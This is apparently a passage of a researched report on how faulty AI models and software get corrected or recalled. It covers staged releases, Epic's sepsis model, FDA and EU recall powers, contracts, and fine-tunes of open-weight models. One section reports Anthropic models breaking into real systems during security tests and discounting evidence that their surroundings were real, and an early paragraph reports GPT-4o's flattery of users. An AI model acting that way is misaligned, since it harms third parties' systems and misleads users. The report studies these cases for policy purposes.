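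The trial group was poorly suited to detecting this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Training and testing therefore had the same weakness, since both relied partly on what users liked. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistaken view that the update was an improvement.

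### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. It runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of new detection rules, and at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a faulty one (CrowdStrike, 2024).

The underlying error dated from February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every test rule, and the first few rules released to customers, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. An automatic check had approved the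 file because it was designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The affected organizations included hospitals, airlines and banks.

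Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected, according to the company's report as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024). In this case, a device that missed the update, like the pump in the storeroom, would have been safer than one that received it.

Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many could not run long enough to download a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online. A hosted AI model is easier to restore, but restoring it does not correct the letters it has already written or undo the effects of advice people have already taken.

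### What caution costs while the old fault is live

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, first to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, pausing after each stage to look for problems. If the July file had gone first to a representative 1% of the affected machines, and the company had taken the same 78 minutes to react, the file would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates.

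Staged release prolongs harm when the update corrects a fault, because everyone still waiting keeps the old version. For example, a model might leave a drug out of 20 discharge letters a day across all its customers. If the developer gave the corrected version to 1% of customers for a day, 10% for two days and 50% for two more before releasing it to everyone, the old version would produce about 76 more faulty letters, the equivalent of 3.8 days with no fix.

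Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how likely the new version is to contain an unknown regression and how much harm that regression would do. Suppose it would spoil 200 letters a day at full release, and the developer would notice within a day and roll back. On these numbers, staging does less harm on average only if the chance of such a regression is above about 30%. If the regression would spoil 2,000 letters a day, a chance of 4% is enough.

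This calculation makes staging look more effective than it is, because in the milder case a 1% group would produce only two spoiled letters on the first day, and those are easy to miss. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of appearing even once, and someone then has to recognise it. A crash is obvious within minutes, but OpenAI took a weekend to recognise flattery, and a missing drug might not be discovered until the patient is back in hospital. The length of each stage should depend on how long the likely faults take to be noticed.

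A developer's trial can also miss faults that matter only to one customer, so customers need to compare the versions on their own cases. The hospital in the first example could run its 1,000 cases through both versions and review the 100 where one was right and the other wrong, which would take a specialist about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Letters are harder to compare because the wording nearly always changes, so the software would have to extract something comparable from them, such as the list of drugs. Running the old version twice on the same cases first would show how many differences are due to chance.

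The version with the old fault remains in use at that hospital until the comparison is finished. If the new version arrives through an alias, the hospital may have no chance to compare the two versions beforehand, and with a pinned version it has to finish within the provider's notice period. In the meantime, a pharmacist could check the drug list in every letter, which takes more time but makes the delay much safer.

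Rollback limits the damage from a bad release, but it also brings back whatever the update was meant to fix. OpenAI could safely return to the previous GPT-4o because flattery was the main problem and the earlier version had less of it. If the update had closed a serious security hole, going back would have reopened it for everyone. Changing the standing instructions first, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, can reduce the harm within hours while the company prepares something better.

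### A plan for correcting deployed models

Rollback is only one of the options that O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out for developers of the most capable models. They were writing about dangers that testing before release had missed, or that appeared later because users found new ways to extend a model. They describe five kinds of correction:

| Correction | Example |
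|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who have misused the model |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous answers or remove a feature |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market |

A narrow correction causes less disruption for other users. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and customers start building agents that can work for long periods without supervision. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other protections.

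The exemption works only if the company knows in advance which customers need it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore begin with preparation. At this stage, the developer decides what would trigger a correction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead, perhaps a less capable model or a human operator. The later stages are monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery, which includes repairing the model and finding out what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving this work to a permanent security team.

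They also expect developers to hesitate. A shutdown can break customers' software, cost the company money and send business to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use every day would be a much harder decision.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the proposal as part of a broader security plan, and developers have since adopted parts of it. Microsoft, for example, can retire a model in an emergency. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release, add tests for flattery, sometimes try updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Google uses automatic redirects for routine retirements, but they could also serve as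 an emergency fallback. But in its account of April 2025, OpenAI describes staff watching the model over a weekend and then making a judgement, and it mentions no threshold set beforehand.

The framework covers only models whose developer still controls access, and O'Brien and colleagues say most of these restrictions would be unenforceable on open weights. Even for hosted models, they want developers to write customer contracts that explicitly permit the corrections. A developer that has to argue with its largest customers about whether it may restrict a model will lose time while the faulty model stays in use.

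## Contracts and law: who can order a recall

OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran every copy and did not need its users' permission. Corrections are much slower when the party that knows of a fault can't change the copies in use. The person harmed is often a third party, who may not know the software exists.

| Faulty product | Who knows of the fault | Who can change the copy | Who bears the harm |
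|---|---|---|---|
| Old kidney equation in a small analyser | Specialist societies | Manufacturer | Patient |
| Sepsis model in a hospital's records system | Outside researchers, then the vendor | Vendor and hospital together | Patient |
| Hosted model inside a letter-writing program | Model provider, or a doctor who spots an error | Provider or program vendor | Patient |

A body with authority over whoever controls the copy can force a correction, as the transplant network did with waiting times. But it may have good reason not to use that authority. The Veterans Health Administration ordered its laboratories to change their kidney equation, but moved more slowly on lung equations. In 2023, according to List and colleagues, its national office was still analysing the likely effects and consulting veterans, while some of its medical centres had already changed equations on their own.

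### Sepsis alerts at hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells patient-record software, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

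Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). With an alert at a score of 6 or more, their figures give this result:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did only a little better than chance. It was even less useful to doctors who were already treating the patients it flagged. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

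The researchers summarised its accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it

A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Epic also pointed out that customers could adjust the model to their own practice, but that leaves each hospital to discover that the model needs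 adjusting.

Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. It also relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a poor warning sign because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. The new version was released in August 2022 according to Becker's, but in November 2022 according to Dutta and colleagues.

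### Replacing the sepsis model

Epic began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data before using it on patients, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Updating therefore took much more work than downloading a new version.

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, first matched the model's inputs to the equivalent entries in its own records. It then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024 it ran the trained model, storing a score every 15 minutes without showing the scores to doctors or nurses. At the end of that test, 21 months after the November 2022 release, the group had still not decided whether to use the model in care.

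A hospital also has to choose the cut-off score that sets off an alert. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the new version at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more cases.

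The new version was better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It still produced many false alarms, and at Michigan the study had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients lacked the first-hour blood count that the model requires. Every site trained the model first, so the results don't show how well it works without that step.

Yet many hospitals stayed on the original version. In May 2025, 125 organisations used the old version and 78 used the new one, according to Epic figures reported by Dutta and colleagues. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the new version came out.

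Some of those organisations may have had a decent reason to keep the original model. It did much better at some sites than at others, and a small hospital may not have the staff to train and test a new one. But a hospital that had never checked its own results could not know whether the model worked well there. Epic could have set an end date for the original, as providers of hosted models do, but that might have left some hospitals with no sepsis alerts or with a model they hadn't tested.

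No outside body was well placed to force a change. Hospitals ran the original model without FDA clearance, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that nobody had to report to a central body when faulty AI affected a patient's care.

### Approving an update in advance

The FDA has more control over software it regulates as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA clears a particular version, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This requirement protects patients from careless updates but can also delay a correction.

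A predetermined change control plan reduces that delay. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that meets it without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA this power for all types of device in section 515C of the device law. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how it applies to AI.

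Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain a lung-scan model on new images as long as it still detects at least 85% of tumours. The company can immediately release a retrained version that detects 88%, but not one that detects 83%. A version that also checks for heart disease needs a new submission however well it performs, because the plan does not cover that use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must follow the plan exactly.

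Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in the training data. The developers also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. These checks are sensible, but a model can pass them and still get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right.

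Only 28 of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators finalised common principles for these plans in August 2026, so more devices may have them in future.

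A plan lets a manufacturer release an update but doesn't require a hospital to install it. It may also be little help to a company whose device runs on somebody else's language model. If the provider retires that model and the plan covers only retraining, the company would probably need a new submission, and the provider could shut the model down before the FDA decides. The rules for such devices are still unsettled. The FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices in August, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with conflicting advice.

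### What a device recall involves

Under US device law, a recall means that a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. Most recalls are corrections, so the device stays where it is and gets new software, a repair or revised instructions. Companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

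If a company refuses to recall a device that would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can first order it to stop distribution and tell users to stop using the device. After giving the company a chance to be heard, the FDA can order a recall. But under section 518(e) of the device law, the recall cannot cover devices held by individuals, or those in hospitals if the FDA judges that removing them would be more dangerous than continued use. Congress evidently recognised that taking away a faulty device can hurt the people who depend on it.

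The best-known count of AI device recalls is Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum. They matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Nearly all of the recalls fell into four groups:

| Cause according to the manufacturer | Recalls | Units |
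|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. But an estimated 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year, so those 79 recalls probably involved only about 30 devices. Lee and colleagues also counted a recall once for every device it covered, so a single fault could add several to the total. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

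At the end of the study, 108 recalls (59.3%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall is one the FDA has not closed, though some of the devices may already have the correction.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after approval. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the stand-alone software. Hardware can break in more ways, but companies may also fix software through ordinary updates that never appear in the recall database. Lee and colleagues could not count those updates either. The low recall rate for stand-alone software is therefore weak evidence that the software is rarely wrong.

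Poor testing before release seems to be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which the researchers suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to process a recall.

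Of the 162 recalls that Chen, Teng and colleagues examined, manufacturers blamed the software's design for 68 and changes to the software for only seven, although 37 were still under investigation. For these devices, faults present from the start seem to have been a bigger problem than faults introduced by updates. The balance could be different for language models, which change far more often.

### What European regulators can order

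The EU AI Act has separate recall powers for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems have sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to diagnose patients. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, can do many tasks and may be built into thousands of products.

Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. Article 26 requires users such as hospitals to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous, and to inform the provider and the authorities. If the provider does nothing, Article 79 lets national authorities demand a correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most. A rule like Article 26 would have helped with the Epic model, because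 the first hospital to find the problem would have had to report it.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities can use it to demand a correction only when a system breaks a rule already in force. Articles 20 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, ordinary EU device law still requires manufacturers to correct or recall devices that don't comply.

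The Commission's power over general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

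The Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to meet their duties. GPT-4.1 is one of these models, and OpenAI will stop serving it in January 2027. A model can therefore be released and retired before its provider has to comply.

A recall of a general-purpose model would also be hard on companies that had built products on it. The Commission deals only with the model's provider, so a hospital would again depend on its vendor to tell it about the recall.

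### What the American bills would change

No US agency has explicit power to recall a general-purpose AI model the way the FDA can recall a medical device. Three proposals in Congress would go some way towards creating one, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

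Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is useful for new models, but by itself it does not address models that hospitals already use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would lead to a block.

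The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn of a fault at the same time as the developer, so whoever can order a recall would find out sooner. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would continue after release, giving developers a financial reason to withdraw a faulty model before anyone ordered them to. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 in service.

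### What the contracts say

Until laws like these take effect, contracts and published policies settle most disputes over when a model changes and who pays for it.

Providers promise notice before they retire a model, but OpenAI and Microsoft can shorten it for reasons of safety, security or compliance. Customers should want this exception, because a six-month notice period without exceptions would keep a dangerous model running for six months. But the wording also matters to them, because the promise of notice would protect them very little if a provider could call any retirement a safety measure.

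Customers of a hosted model can refuse an update only until the old version's retirement date, by pinning that version or, on Microsoft's service, by choosing never to upgrade. Epic's customers in effect had a much stronger right to refuse, since more than 100 organisations were still running the old sepsis model years after its replacement appeared. I would not want either arrangement for a model that helps treat patients, because Microsoft's can force a hospital to switch before it has finished testing and Epic's let hospitals put off the decision indefinitely.

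The customer normally pays for testing a replacement. In the earlier example, a specialist needed about 17 hours to review the cases on which two versions disagreed. The same review at 5,000 hospitals and clinics would take about 85,000 hours. The provider chooses the retirement date but doesn't pay for those hours, so it has less reason than it should to keep an old version running a little longer. A contract could correct this by requiring the provider to keep both versions available during testing, or to give customers a credit when it retires a model early.

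Customers can recover little if a faulty model causes a large loss. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally limited liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. A hospital that had paid $30,000 in that period and faced $2 million in claims over faulty letters could usually recover no more than $30,000.

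Customers who stay on an old version can also lose legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against some copyright claims over its AI's output, but only if they use certain safeguards. When it adds a requirement for an existing service, its published conditions give customers six months to comply or lose the protection. A provider could apply the same rule to a withdrawn model and stop covering customers who don't switch by a set date. Even without such a clause, a hospital that kept using a model after a clear warning would struggle to defend that choice in court.

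Contracts would work better if they treated routine retirement and safety corrections separately. A provider that retires a model to free up computers can give a year's notice, but one that discovers a dangerous fault needs permission to restrict the model the same day, along with a list of customers who need a fallback, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The contract should also require every reseller to pass on a warning within a fixed time, because the provider may not know which hospitals use its model.

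### The call to recall AI agents

In October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a recall of AI agents that can use the internet and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that companies should withdraw these agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. He wanted the US government to impose a temporary recall and dismissed its request for more disclosure as far too weak.

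Marcus was responding to a series of break-ins by agents. In late September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) had cited an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents. His case is strongest on who decides. The companies learn of the incidents first, control the agents and earn money from them, while the owners of the websites and computer systems that the agents attack have no contract with anyone involved. A recall order would give those owners some protection. Marcus also proposed measures besides a recall. In August he had told Brangham (2026) on PBS that companies should have to follow evolving best practices, with criminal liability if they failed to and caused harm. In November, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) repeated his call for independent scientific review before release, similar to the FDA's.

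There are serious arguments against a general recall. Most of the incidents in the Axios report were not known to have caused real-world harm, and a count of incidents is little help in estimating how often agents go wrong without the number of tasks they completed. Some of the worst cases happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Recalling agents from customers would not have prevented any of these break-ins.

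The configuration mistake doesn't fully excuse the models' behavior. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent that does this in a test could do it for a customer, so Marcus has a point, even though a market recall would not have covered these cases.

Marcus's comparison with cars also allows a narrower remedy than he proposed. A carmaker that recalls a model for bad brakes usually repairs the brakes and returns the car. Similarly, the provider of a hosted agent could block its access to most of the internet, or require a person to approve risky actions, and leave the rest of the product running. A regulator could order these restrictions within hours and lift them when the agent passed an agreed test. Marcus did not say what test would end his recall. Without one, a temporary ban could last indefinitely,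 or end as soon as the companies put enough pressure on the regulator.

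## Open weights and fine-tunes: copies nobody can call back

An order to restrict a hosted agent could take effect within hours, but it would do little about a model with open weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a correction but can't install it for them.

### From one file to a clinic's software

Suppose a developer publishes a language model that sometimes leaves a drug out of a summary. A hospital group downloads it from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models. Somebody uploads an identical copy, or mirror, to another page. A volunteer compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), so that it runs on an office computer. The hospital group trains its copy further on its own discharge letters and publishes this fine-tune. A hobbyist merges the fine-tune with another, perhaps by averaging their weights, and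 a software company builds the merged model into a product for clinics.

If the developer then discovers the missing drugs, this is roughly what it can do:

| Copy | Can the developer see it? | Can it notify the holder? | Can it change the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Only as part of a total | Only if people had to register | No |
| Mirror | If the page is public | Through whoever uploaded it | No |
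| Compressed version | If the page is public | Through whoever uploaded it | No |
| Fine-tune | If its maker published it and named the base | Through its maker | No |
| Merged model | If its maker published it and listed the parents | Through its maker | No |
| Product | Rarely | Only by public announcement | No |

The last column has a partial exception. Some fine-tunes come as an adapter, a small file of changes that the user's software combines with the base model when it starts. If that software fetches the latest base by name, the developer can replace the file behind the name, much as a provider points an alias to a new model. But models on Hugging Face sit in version-controlled repositories, according to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), so a user can request a fixed version instead. A computer without a connection will also keep using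 the copy it has.

Download totals are a poor guide to the number of copies. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count every request for a model's files. A company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds one to the total, while an automatic test that downloads it every night adds 365 a year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers five years of download history for 851,000 models, but even a complete download log doesn't record what happens to a file after it leaves the site.

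People with no connection to the developer do much of the repackaging. Of 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, the Qwen team published only 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If the team corrected all 54, more than 99.8% of the conversions would stay as they were. Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

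### Model family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, built family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They linked each model to its parent using tags on the models' pages, which can identify the parent and mark the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed version or a merge.

One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. The base had 18 direct children: 13 compressed versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, and the other 128 models all descend from those two. If IBM wrote to the makers of all 18 children, it would reach the makers of 12% of the descendants and would need them to pass the message on to the rest.

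Few lines of descent are that long. The study's counts imply that 191,072 fine-tunes had a recorded parent, 40,922 of them (21%) had a grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) had a great-grandparent. Some of that depth comes from developers, who often publish both a raw base model and their own fine-tune of it. But the tags are voluntary and cover only public models, so a hospital's private fine-tune does not appear in any tree. The trees have also grown since the study. By late November 2026, more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

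A model's licence doesn't always carry over to models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, and in 15% of them the child had a different licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Where that licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires passing on the Gemma agreement. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, and people who build on the relicensed models may never learn that those terms existed.

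Model cards, the pages that describe what a model is for and what is wrong with it, also get shorter. A parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. If IBM added a warning to Granite's card, someone using a model three generations removed from Granite would probably not see it. The study compared licences, languages and documentation, not behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a fault passes from parent to child.

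### How long people keep using old models

Engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to research cited by Hugging Face, but people can keep using the model for years. In Hugging Face's August analysis, The AI Wire reports, none of the site's 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 may be older, because the site dates everything uploaded before March 2022 to that month.

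The extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it accounted for 9.1% of all downloads in a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models. Automatic tests and repeated downloads surely explain part of this, but users also have a good reason to keep a working embedding model, because replacing it means recomputing their stored vectors. Nobody has withdrawn this model, so its popularity isn't a failure of de-adoption.

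Older language models remain popular as well. By May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, had 152.4 million lifetime downloads, more than any other model of its size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023, had 31.2 million. These totals are rough. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand, who removed suspicious spikes from their older data, count 476 million for the whole Llama family up to March 2026.

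Customers who rent open models by the request seem to switch models much faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on many hosts, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model was in the top ten. These customers can switch by changing the model name in their software and have no model file of their own to replace.

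About a tenth of new derivative models on Hugging Face in early 2026 still had a Llama parent, although Meta had released little in the previous year. If someone found a fault in an old Llama model today, the developer would have to consider future fine-tunes as well as existing ones.

### Why a corrected base leaves its fine-tunes unchanged

Write the base model's weights as W. Fine-tuning changes them by a difference, D, to give the weights of the fine-tune:

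W' = W + D

The maker of a fine-tune normally saves the full weights W', not just the change D. If the developer later corrects the base by a change C, the new base is W2 = W + C, but W' does not change because it is a separate file with no link to W. A fault in W therefore remains in W' unless D happened to remove it.

Someone who has W and W' can subtract one from the other to recover D, and then add D to the corrected base:

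W2 + D = W + C + D = W' + C

This may not give the user what they want, which is the old fine-tune with the correction added, because the effects of weights do not simply add up. A language model calculates in many layers, and later weights multiply the results of earlier ones, so the effect of C depends on what D has done to the other weights.

A toy model with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies the weights and includes a certain drug in the letter only if the answer is at least 1. The faulty base has weights of 1 and 0.5, so the answer is 0.5 and the drug is missing. The developer raises the second weight to 1.2, which makes the answer 1.2. Two hospitals had already fine-tuned the old base, and both had lowered the first weight:

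| Fine-tune | On the old base | On the corrected base |
|---|---|---|
| First weight lowered by 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, drug missing | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, drug included |
| First weight lowered by 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, drug missing | 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, drug missing |

Both hospitals moved their fine-tuning to the corrected base, but only the first hospital's model got the correction. A real model has billions of weights, so nobody could tell by looking at them whether the correction had carried over. The hospitals would have to test the new models on letters where the old ones had failed.

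The calculation is possible only if both bases have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. If the developer has added layers, D can't be added directly to W2. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a way to realign the fine-tuning to fit the new version, without retraining or extra data. For models with different numbers of layers, it suggests removing redundant layers or repeating the last one. It also warns that users need to keep checking the results for errors and bias.

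### What happens when fine-tuning moves to a new version

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried the simple addition on several families of open models. In one experiment they took the difference between Meta's raw Llama 3.0 and its fine-tuned "Instruct" version, and added it to raw Llama 3.1. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

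| Test | Raw 3.1 | Raw 3.1 plus old fine-tuning | Meta's 3.0 Instruct | Meta's 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

The combined model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own new version, which is impressive for an operation that needs no training. In mathematics and general knowledge, though, it performed about as well as the old Instruct model and missed most of the new one's improvement. The two base models scored nearly the same on all four tests, so this experiment can't show whether an improvement in the base model would carry over to the combined model.

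Another of their experiments comes closer to answering that. They took five snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at different points in its training. Between the third and fourth snapshots, the developers had switched to training material with more science and mathematics, and the raw model's score on school mathematics rose from 24.4% to 64.5%. The final snapshot scored 65.5%. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned each snapshot on mathematics problems and moved the differences to the final one:

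| Fine-tuning added to the final snapshot | School mathematics score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the first snapshot | 19.6% |
| From the second | 17.3% |
| From the third | 70.3% |
| From the fourth | 77.1% |
| Trained directly on the final snapshot | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning carried over from the two earliest snapshots erased most of what the base model had learned, though it was meant to improve the model's mathematics. Fine-tuning carried over from the fourth snapshot worked slightly better than training the final one directly. Moving a fine-tune to a closely related version may therefore be safe, but a company that has skipped several versions could lose the improvement it wanted.

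The researchers repaired the damage by fine-tuning the two worst combinations again, which brought both to almost 79%. But this requires the training examples, which a company that downloaded somebody else's fine-tune may not have.

In a milder test, on general knowledge in Sinhala, the newer Llama Instruct model scored 33.0% and the older one 23.3%. Adding Sinhala fine-tuning made for the older model to the newer one lowered its score to 32.3%, so nearly all of the improvement survived. None of these experiments tracked the correction of a particular fault, such as a missing drug, and such a fault could return without changing the average score.

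### Withdrawn datasets

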